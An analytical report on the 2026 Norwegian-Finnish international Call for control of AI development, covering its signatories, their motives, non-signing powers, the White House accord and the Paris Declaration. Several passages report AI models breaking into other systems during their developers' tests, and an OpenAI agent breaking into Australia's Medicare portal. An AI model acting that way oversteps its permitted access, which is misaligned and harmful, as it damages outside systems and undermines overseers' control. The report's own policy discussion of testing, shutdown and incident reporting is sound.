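Perspektif could much more easily have counted Finland twice because it has two names, in which case the list had 25 countries. If Perspektif counted correctly, there were 26. Either way, one or two countries would have joined in addition to the four that GIGAZINE had added. Perspektif doesn't identify them, but it reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland were not on the list.

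The number of countries on September 25 was probably 24, 25 or 26, but no dated copy of the list confirms which. The uncertainty makes little difference to the Call's political weight, but it affects how fast support seems to have grown. Comparing Stanciuc's 21 with Perspektif's 26 suggests that five countries joined in three days. If Stanciuc counted Finland twice, the actual increase since the launch was between four and six.

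### The official lists and the latest figure

Norway and Finland each published their own copy of the Call, which made the confusion worse. The President of Finland posted a web page with the launch list, while the Norwegian government posted a PDF and an announcement titled "International call for enhanced control of AI development".

The Norwegian government seems to have updated its PDF without changing the address. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen linked to the PDF in their NRK report on launch day, alongside the 22 names. Four days later, Perspektif linked to the same address and described a longer list there.

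This helps readers who want the newest list but makes old reports harder to check. A reader who follows the link in a launch-day article may find more names than the article mentions, and might wrongly conclude that the reporter missed some. A reporter who worked from the Finnish page of September 21 would have had the launch list, no matter how late the article appeared. The EU AI Act Newsletter may have relied on that page.

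The latest known figure is from early November, when the Slovak news site Teraz.sk put the number at about 30 countries. The count in late September was 24 to 26, so roughly four to six more had joined by then. The September lists don't include their names.

At least one of the September additions, Romania, seems to have stayed involved. On October 28, its foreign minister, Dan Neculaescu, wrote on social media that he had represented the country at a high-level meeting whose name began with "Call", as Meilă reported in *ForMin Neculaescu* (2026). This was probably a follow-up meeting among the Call's supporters. His attendance doesn't show that he signed for Romania, since the president or prime minister could have endorsed the text.

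### The published figures by date

| Date (2026) | Source | Figure | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21 | President of the Republic of Finland | 22 leaders from 20 countries | All names, then countries; correct |
| September 22 | AFP, in The Jakarta Post | More than 20 countries | Probably names or national leaders, rounded |
| September 22 | The Hague Insider | 21 countries, with 22 in the web address | Probably all names, then a partial correction |
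| September 22 | Stanciuc | 21 countries and the Commission | Probably national leaders, with Finland counted twice; possibly a longer list |
| September 23 | Hindustan Times | Over 20 leaders | People; correct |
| September 23 | Le Monde Informatique | More than 20 countries and the Commission president | Probably the launch list, rounded up |
| September 24 | GIGAZINE | 22 countries and the Commission | Countries on a longer list, without Denmark and Bahrain |
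| September 25 | Perspektif | 26 countries and von der Leyen | A longer list of 24, 25 or 26 countries |
| By September 25 | Die Welt | Germany and 21 further countries | Probably all names on the launch list |
| September 28 | Eriksen | 22 leaders, but Støre "and 22 other" leaders in the summary | All names on the launch list; the summary has one too many |
| October 6 | EU AI Act Newsletter | Finland, Norway and 20 others | Probably all names on the launch list |
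| Early November | Teraz.sk | About 30 countries | Countries on a later list, approximately |

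## How were the signatories recruited, and why did they join?

Støre and Stubb agreed on a joint appeal at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, about a week before they published the Call. They then recruited other leaders, mostly by phone and text message. The leaders who explained that month why they had joined mainly cited safety. Earlier policies suggest that some governments also wanted better access to AI, and that most wanted more say over a technology that foreign companies control.

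### From the first contacts to publication

Canada had made agreements on AI with both Norway and Finland that spring. On March 20, Norway's then digitalisation minister, Karianne Tung, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, signed a joint statement on AI and digital sovereignty, which roughly means not depending on foreign suppliers for essential digital services. Tung wanted "robust options" in language models and other digital tools, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI* (2026). On April 14, Carney and Stubb issued a broader statement in Ottawa that covered AI, powerful computers, quantum research, the Arctic and defence, according to AI Governance Tracker's summary, *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*. Both agreements emphasised securing technology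 rather than testing dangerous models.

In September, the warnings from inside the AI companies gave these governments a more urgent issue to address. Digi.no reported on September 16 that Støre was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and was prepared to discuss it at the UN.

He didn't mention an appeal. But according to NTB's launch-day report, also on Digi.no, the Rovaniemi dinner took place a week before September 21, so he and Stubb had probably already agreed on an appeal. Officially, the dinner was about the Arctic. Keeping quiet would have made sense, since an appeal signed by only two Nordic countries would have been embarrassing.

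Other future signatories were making their own plans that week. On September 16, von der Leyen gave her State of the Union address. A day later, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026) reported that Jetten wanted a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules. The Netherlands planned talks with like-minded partners on the sidelines of the General Assembly, and Jetten also backed a Dutch AI safety institute. His name was on the launch list four days after the report.

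The best account of an individual recruitment is in The Wall Street Journal's *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Støre texted Carney to ask him to join, and said Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." The article doesn't date the exchange, but places it around the time Carney was discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The two met on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. France signed two days after publication, so the conversation may have helped, although Macron's government was already pressing the Security Council to take up AI.

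Carney answered in ten minutes, too little time for his government to examine the text in any detail. He could do so because he already held the view expressed in the Call and because it would not oblige Canada to do anything.

By then Støre and Stubb were also seeking support well beyond their usual partners. NTB describes a week of hectic phone calls to countries "in the east, west, south and north" to gather as much support as possible during the UN high-level week. Støre spoke to Guterres about two days before the launch. He said Guterres had welcomed the appeal and would probably make AI a main point of his UN speech. On Sunday, September 20, Støre was on his way to Canada for talks with Carney.

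Zeff and colleagues call the leaders behind the push a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. That description fits the text messages better than the launch list, which includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The accounts of the phone campaign leave out who called these governments and which others Støre and Stubb approached. A country missing from the list may therefore have refused, run out of time or never received a call.

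A sentence just before the Call's three requests probably made recruiting easier. In it, the signatories welcome other recent efforts to manage the risks of frontier technologies, without naming any. Carney could count his proposal for an international board among these efforts, and von der Leyen could count hers for closer cooperation. Nobody had to drop a plan or choose between plans in order to sign.

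### How Norway and Finland shared the initiative

Both governments describe a joint initiative. According to the Finnish president's press release, Stubb and Støre made the appeal and both encourage other countries to join. The Norwegian prime minister's office, quoted by Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, also presents the two leaders together, and NTB reports that they agreed in Rovaniemi to front the initiative. Each country's headlines favour its own leader. The Finnish press release puts Stubb first, and the Digi.no headline credits Norway alone.

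Støre did more of the recorded recruiting than Stubb. He texted Carney, spoke to Guterres and flew to Ottawa. But most of this comes from interviews with Støre, and Stubb may have made just as many calls. The order of the names is slightly better evidence of a larger Norwegian role. Alphabetical order would put Finland before Norway, and diplomatic protocol usually puts a president before a prime minister, so someone must have chosen to put Norway first, though perhaps only as a courtesy to Støre. But Finland hosted the dinner and supplied two of the signatures.

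Støre and Stubb gave similar reasons. Støre said in the Norwegian release that controlling the risks takes political action and clear expectations that technology companies will accept responsibility. He worried about loss of control and also wanted to prevent people from using AI to do great harm. He hoped AI would bring scientific breakthroughs, more competitive companies and better public services. Stubb also emphasized human control, and his main image was of humans in the driver's seat.

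The Finnish press release is more alarming than the Call. It cites Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity, alongside the climate and inequality crises. The Call contains no such language, presumably because some of the other signatories would not have accepted it, or because Støre and Stubb did not want to take the time to find out whether they would.

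NTB asked Støre how such an appeal could succeed while leaders such as Donald Trump rejected more regulation. He replied that new challenges are never easy, but you can't begin by giving up. He conceded that progress would depend heavily on China and the United States. He also saw the G7 as a way to involve the United States, since any agreement there would include it. This is correct but a bit optimistic, because the United States, as a member, can also block an agreement.

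### Canada

Canada had the most developed proposal of its own. In the week before the Call, Carney backed a worldwide "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to watch for dangers in the world's financial system and coordinate the national authorities that supervise banks. Its decisions are not legally binding.

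The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Solomon then talked to G20 countries about AI safety on September 18 and to his G7 counterparts about the board on September 22, the day after the launch. The board would evaluate AI models before their release. The Financial Stability Board does less for banks, because it leaves the supervision of individual banks to national authorities.

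Carney's plan and the Call's third request overlap but could lead to very different institutions. The Financial Stability Board has members from only about two dozen countries, including the United States and China. A similar board for AI could start small, with the countries that matter most for frontier models. An institution created by UN member states would give far more countries a say but would probably take longer. Canada could still pursue either option after signing the Call.

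Canada's interest in strict oversight was fairly new. A previous government's bill to regulate AI died in January 2025, when the prime minister at the time suspended parliament. Solomon began his term that spring by promising to focus less on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. By September 2026 he was calling AI safety a key government priority. The incidents and warnings of that summer are the obvious explanation for the change, and Carney's background in financial regulation may have made an international board seem like a natural remedy.

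Canada also kept working on its proposal after the high-level week. In November, Carney called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026). On December 3, Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Two and a half months of lobbying had not produced a board, but that effort is better evidence of Canada's commitment than a reply to a text message within ten minutes.

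### The European Commission

In her State of the Union address, von der Leyen had already said she wanted to pace frontier models because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The Call gave her a first, modest result with one of the two countries she had named. The signatories ask for less than she did, since they do not request any pacing.

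She had already raised the subject in her 2023 address, when she quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She proposed an international panel of scientists, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to advise governments. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, which fulfils part of her proposal.

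The Commission also has a practical interest in the first two requests. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already evaluate them and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. If other governments adopted similar rules, European requirements would look less like a special burden, and American companies would have less reason to release their models later in Europe than elsewhere. This interest doesn't make von der Leyen's concern about safety insincere, but it does mean that the Commission gave up very little by signing.

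### Germany and Australia

The best guide to why the remaining governments joined is what they did before September 2026. Their past policies can show what they stood to gain from the Call, but are weaker evidence of why their leaders agreed that week.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. The three governments feared that such rules would hold back European developers. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead, through codes of conduct for the companies that develop the models. The phrase is close to one reading of the Call's first request, in which companies make testing compulsory in their own rulebooks.

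That was under Merz's predecessor, but Merz has also wanted lighter regulation. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, Germany and France called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Those rules cover uses that matter to ordinary German companies, such as sorting job applications. The Call deals with frontier models, which no German company makes, so Merz could support strict tests for foreign developers while still asking the EU for lighter rules for German industry.

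Albanese's position was more awkward, because he signed a text containing the words "mandatory pre-deployment testing" nine months after his government set aside the idea of a separate AI law. In September 2024 the government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including a duty to test models, and suggested applying them to the most advanced general-purpose models too. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and a new safety institute instead.

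This apparent contradiction has at least two possible explanations. The incidents of summer 2026 may have changed the government's mind, or Albanese may have preferred an international rule to a national one that companies could avoid by not offering their best models in Australia. A new Australian bill on testing would be a good sign that the government had changed its mind.

Australia has been willing to regulate American technology companies on its own when it saw a clear harm. In December 2025 it began enforcing a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. Albanese had promoted that law at an event in New York during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, and von der Leyen spoke there in support. Both signatories had therefore already used the General Assembly to build support for stricter rules on technology.

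### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore had worked on AI safety longer than most of the other launch signatories. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and other countries to agree on the most important open problems in AI safety. The result was the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Few governments could have hosted that meeting, because few are on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

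Small states have another reason to want international rules, since they rarely get to write the rules that large states agree among themselves. Singapore founded the Forum of Small States at the UN in 1992, and in 2024 it worked with Rwanda to publish a guide to AI policy for small states. The Call's second request, for expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, fits this work closely. Singapore could also plausibly host a regional testing centre, which could bring it business and influence.

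The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and has since spent heavily on the technology. Its stake in the industry makes it unusual among the signatories. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It could lose money if strict tests delayed their products, or if a serious accident led to much harsher rules. An investor in several competing companies might well prefer testing that applies to all of them, because none would then fall behind by being careful.

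Singapore has a similar interest through its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, a large investor in Anthropic. Both governments therefore had a financial stake in companies the signatories want to control, though these holdings don't show why either government signed.

The Emirates also need American permission to import the advanced chips for their new data centres. Supporting international oversight could reassure Washington that the country can be trusted with powerful technology, but it could also annoy an administration that dislikes such oversight. That may be one reason the foreign minister signed instead of the president, though Bahrain and Türkiye also had their foreign ministers sign, and they depend less on chips.

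### Kenya and South Africa

In its national AI strategy, published in March 2025, Kenya's government plans to build up computing infrastructure, local data and research to make the country a leading centre for AI in Africa. The Call's passages on fair access to benefits and expertise suit these goals well.

Without those passages, Ruto would have had much less reason to join. Mandatory testing of American models does little for a government that worries about having too few computers. It could hurt Kenya if companies responded by releasing their models first in a few rich markets.

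South Africa made a similar argument when it chaired the G20 in 2025. It set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development, whose agenda covered both safety and access to the technology. Ramaphosa continued that policy by signing the call.

He also had a reason to prefer the UN to smaller groups. At the end of 2025 the United States, which took over the G20 chair for 2026, said it would not invite South Africa to the group's meetings. If the G20 or the G7 wrote the rules for frontier models that year, South Africa would have no part in writing them. The Call's third request is addressed to UN member states, so no single government can exclude South Africa by withholding an invitation.

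### Safety, access and influence

The leaders in Norway, Finland, Canada and the Commission whose statements from that month are on record put safety first. On its own, this is weak evidence of their motives, because a politician who signs an appeal about dangerous technology will cite the danger as the reason, whatever else the government hopes to get.

The timing is better evidence of motive. Norway and Canada had been cooperating on digital sovereignty since March, and Canada and Finland since April, but Støre and Stubb launched an appeal about control only after the break-ins and the executives' warnings. Fear of an accident, together with the convenient date of the General Assembly, can explain why they acted in the third week of September, which a wish to depend less on American technology cannot.

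Access to the benefits of AI probably mattered most to Kenya and South Africa. Støre and Stubb needed signatures from outside Europe, and the promise not to widen the gap between countries gave those governments something in return. But the promise includes no money, computing power or training places, and the rich signatories do not say which of them would pay.

Nearly all the signatories wanted influence. Støre complained to The Wall Street Journal that, as he understood Trump, only beating China mattered. Governments outside that contest would have to live with its results. By joining the Call, they could at least propose a forum in which they would have a vote, and each additional signatory would make the proposal harder to ignore.

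The three motives are compatible for now because the Call is general, but they would start to conflict once governments negotiated details. Slow, thorough testing before release would improve safety, while Kenya might prefer quick and cheap access to new models. A small board of the kind Carney describes could begin work sooner, but it might exclude South Africa again.

### Criticism at home

In Norway, the main complaint was that the Call was too weak. NRK raised this criticism with Micaelsen on launch day and reported harsher criticism a week later. Micaelsen defended using every available diplomatic tool and called AI a "fantastic technology" that needs stronger regulation so that people can use it safely.

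Micaelsen's answer is reasonable as diplomacy, since Norway cannot order an American company to open its laboratory. But Norway can set conditions for products sold there, and it adopts many EU product rules through the European Economic Area, the agreement that gives it access to the EU's market. A critic could fairly ask him what the government would do at home while it waited for the UN.

Another objection is that talk of doomsday benefits the AI companies, a view that NRK covered in an article linked from its launch report. Warning that a product might destroy the world also advertises its power. This is a fair reason to distrust the executives' forecasts, on which Støre relied heavily. It is less convincing against the Call as a whole, because the signatories also cite break-ins, which damaged the companies' reputations.

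Solomon, the Canadian minister, said on September 23 that Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for regulation on AI safety and reliability. He had spent the previous days promoting his prime minister's plan to the G7 and the G20, but according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026), he turned to domestic matters when reporters asked whether the government was leading.

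Norway and Finland published the Call on Monday, September 21, but the same article dates it to Tuesday, when Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly. Canadian readers could therefore have mistaken Carney's signature for a reply to Trump, although he had agreed to sign before the speech.

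## Which leading AI countries did not sign, and what did they do instead?

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call by September 22, the day after its launch, according to Stanciuc. France joined a day later. There is no sign that the other five have joined, though Japan and the United Kingdom signed a related declaration in Paris in November. Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with American technology companies, and China favoured oversight within the UN.

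The known reports don't name the last few countries that joined by early November. Japan and India are unlikely to be among them, since either would have been the biggest addition since France, and Støre and Stubb would surely have announced it.

### The United States

When Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN, he was continuing an existing policy. A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. That position is incompatible with most of the Call's third request. It is easier to reconcile with the first request, for testing and outside evaluation. A week after the Call's launch, Trump obtained promises from American companies that partly resemble this request.

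On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord therefore covers the American developers that the Call's signatories most want to influence.

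Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agree to use internal controls to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, and to give the responsible staff enough power to keep models from breaking into other systems. They also agree to hire an independent auditor and have a board committee review the results.

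The auditor checks only whether the company's controls work, whereas the Call's first request is for evaluators to examine the models closely enough to assess the risks. A company with excellent paperwork could still have a dangerous model. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can impose sanctions. The directors who read the reports also answer to shareholders, who may want the next model released quickly.

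Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that the document leaves room for later laws. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but Görgen found no members, timetable or powers for it. A federal law looks unlikely while Trump is in office because he opposes one, Congress is deadlocked, and he promised on the day of the signing never to stifle the technology's growth.

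Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and it gives critics something to hold the companies to. But Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the summer's break-ins.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. These duties are close to parts of the Call's first two requests, and several of the leading companies have their headquarters in California. However, the act has no general requirement for independent evaluation, and California cannot set US foreign policy.

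Trump did accept one international arrangement in the same week as the Call. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump soon played it down, saying "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" Still, a working channel between the two governments could be more useful in an emergency than many more signatures on the Call.

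### China

The Irish Times reported on September 28, 2026, that China dismissed the warnings about AI's risks but was open to oversight within the UN (*Are global controls needed for AI? The United States doesn't think so*). These positions are compatible, because a government can doubt that AI will escape human control and still want a say in the rules, especially if it expects the United States to dominate any smaller forum.

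China had supported something close to the third request well before Norway and Finland did. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

Even the first request is partly familiar in China, where the law already allows the state to hold up a release. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The assessment deals largely with banned content, such as criticism of the political system, so it is a poor substitute for testing whether a model can break into computer networks.

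China has given no known explanation for not signing. Norway and Finland may never have asked it to sign. If they did, the passage on scientists' and executives' warnings would have been awkward for a government that had dismissed such warnings, and "verification" might have meant allowing foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. China may also have preferred its own proposal to one from two NATO members.

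### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is the most surprising country not to have signed. It set up the first AI safety institute, and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. In the week of the launch, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

As far as is known, Burnham didn't publicly explain why that kept him from signing. Having a rival plan is a weak reason, since Carney signed while promoting his own. A better guess is that Burnham hoped to act as a broker and wanted to avoid a position that Trump had rejected. Such caution has a precedent. In February 2025 the British and American governments declined to sign the final statement of an AI summit in Paris, which China, France, India and Japan signed.

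The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement, because all five countries still missing from the Call are members. After the Paris meeting in November 2026, the British government wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement there as easily as in the G7.

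The British government worked with Norway, one of the Call's two initiators. In the joint statement of November 12, published by the Cabinet Office, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and his Norwegian counterpart, Micaelsen, agreed to explore closer work between the UK's AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The two bodies would share methods for testing models and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, including in cybersecurity. The ministers also want their countries' approaches to international AI governance to be "more complementary and interoperable".

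This could be more useful to Norway than a British signature on the Call, but the statement creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources. It does not mention the Call. The ministers' reference to "UK and Norwegian initiatives" suggests that the British government still saw the Call as Norway's project.

A separate British effort produced the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft accepted. LaCasse reported them on December 4 in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles came out of a meeting King Charles III called at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit, drafted them, though the headline credits the UK. They are better evidence of companies' willingness to sign general pledges than of government policy.

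### Japan and India

Neither Japan nor India is known to have given a reason for not signing, and Stanciuc offers none. Both governments have been wary of strict AI laws. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and contains no fines, and India's official guidelines from November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for now. Both may have been uncomfortable with the word "mandatory" in the call's first request, though Albanese signed it despite a similar policy.

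Japan did not sign, but probably not because it dislikes international AI agreements in general. It started the Hiroshima process, the G7's work on a code of conduct for AI developers, in 2023, and it signed the Paris Declaration within about a day of its publication.

India's absence is harder to explain. The country hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and has long argued for wider access to the technology, so the Call's passages on access should have appealed to its government. India may have wanted more influence over the wording than it could get in a week of phone calls.

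### The Paris Declaration

On November 9, Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace, where governments, companies and research groups agreed on a new text. France published it as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's copy is titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which is harder to confuse with the Finnish and Norwegian Call. The signatories of the Paris text list that earlier Call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it.

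The main difference is that the Paris signatories make promises themselves, while the Call's signatories mostly ask others to act. The Paris signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with special attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of evaluation materials. If they carry this out, outsiders could compare two companies' test results, which is often difficult when each company designs and reports its own tests.

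Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to be able to shut models down "during training and internal use", which improves on the Call by covering models that never leave the company. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control. Mistral, for example, can switch off its own servers but can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

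The Paris text is weaker on independent evaluation. Developers will support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which leaves them a lot of room to refuse. All signatories do commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which could matter a great deal in the EU but adds little where authorities have set no such standards.

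The third part of the declaration deals with warnings. Signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information on serious ones and on "other material precursor signals of serious harm". That phrase seems to cover near misses, which the Call left out. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, so that employees can report serious risks without losing their jobs.

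The declaration sets no capability thresholds and creates no UN institution. Its signatories will only explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident reporting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks teeth. The criticism is fair as far as enforcement goes, since the text sets no penalty for a signatory who breaks a promise. But some of the promises are specific enough to check. In a year, for example, a journalist could check whether the public collection of evaluation materials exists.

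The copies differ by one word. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lacks "verification". Canada seems to have posted its copy about an hour before France did, so it may have used a slightly earlier draft. Including "verification" brings the text closer to the Call, though no signatory promises any particular form of it.

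### Who signed both texts

The Canadian copy lists six countries. By the next morning, the Dutch copy listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The table compares these nine with the 24 countries known by name to have signed the Call. It also includes the two leading AI powers and India, which signed neither document.

| Signed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
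| Only the Call | Australia, Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Luxembourg, Moldova, Romania, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Only the Paris Declaration | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Neither | China, India, United States |

The first six countries on the Paris list had also signed the Call. Bahrain is on the Paris list, which makes it even less likely that it had withdrawn from the Call in September. Von der Leyen signed only the Call, and neither the European Commission nor the EU is on the Paris list.

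The 18 countries in the second row didn't necessarily reject the Paris text. Only about 50 people joined the meeting, including company executives and researchers, while Norway and Finland had spent a week phoning governments around the world. The declaration also remained open to new signatures. According to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), the United Arab Emirates and dozens of other countries signed a declaration on children's safety in Paris that week, but this appears to be a separate text.

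The bigger difference is that ten companies signed in Paris: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch copy omits Tokyo-based Sakana AI, probably by mistake, since no report mentions a withdrawal. The Canadian copy also names four civil society supporters, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

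Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Declaration, while Google and Meta signed only the accord. Their absence seriously weakens the Paris commitments, because both companies had confirmed break-ins by their own models. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States didn't sign. His attendance suggests that the American government was willing to discuss the subject with the Call's supporters, even though it rejected their conclusions.

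### Can the Call work without the United States and China?

The obvious objection to the Call is that its signatories don't govern the places where companies build most frontier models. Only the American government can send inspectors into an American laboratory or order it to stop training a model. A Norwegian ban on selling an unsafe model wouldn't have prevented the break-ins during companies' own tests. And if American and Chinese companies carry on as before, strict rules elsewhere could burden smaller developers without making the most capable models safer.

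This objection is largely right about the third request, because an institution for verifying compliance could check little without access to American or Chinese laboratories.

The signatories have more room to act on the other requests, because companies want to sell in their markets, and the EU alone has about 450 million people. The market ban that Aguirre proposed in the Future of Life Institute's September 24 statement would use this leverage and wouldn't need Washington's consent. A government could even refuse all of a company's products over what the company does internally, which would put some pressure on models that are never sold.

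Countries have limited leverage from threatening to restrict access to their markets. A small country that acts alone might just lose access to good products. Meta has already withheld some AI models from the EU over its rules, and Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. A threat to restrict access would be credible if the EU and several other large markets made it together, but the Call doesn't commit anyone to that.

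Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, responded to the Call on September 28. The title of his statement urges immediate pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. This work takes place inside the laboratories, so it is especially hard to limit for governments whose main power is over sales.

Common standards are another answer to the objection, because developers would rather pass one well-designed test than twenty different ones. A standard that the signatories agree on could therefore spread to countries that never joined the Call. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan already belong to the international network for AI measurement and evaluation, which the Paris signatories want to use to make test results comparable. Auditors hired under the White House accord will also need methods, and they could use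 the network's.

If governments are slow, the companies may write the standards first. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its planned tasks include defining how companies report incidents. This makes the Call's second request more urgent, and the signatories can work on that request whether or not Trump approves.

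Supporters can also argue that a coalition can start without every major power. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Støre's own example, took effect in 1970 without China and France, which both had nuclear weapons and joined only in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to that treaty from the beginning, while neither of today's two leading AI powers has signed the Call. So far its supporters have brought in France and then worked with the United Kingdom and Japan on a different text. That is useful progress among allies, but the hardest part, winning over the two leading powers, remains.

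Sharing incident reports is the signatories' best chance of doing something useful. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. Australia could legally require any company that does business there to report such incidents promptly, and could pass each report to the other signatories the same day.
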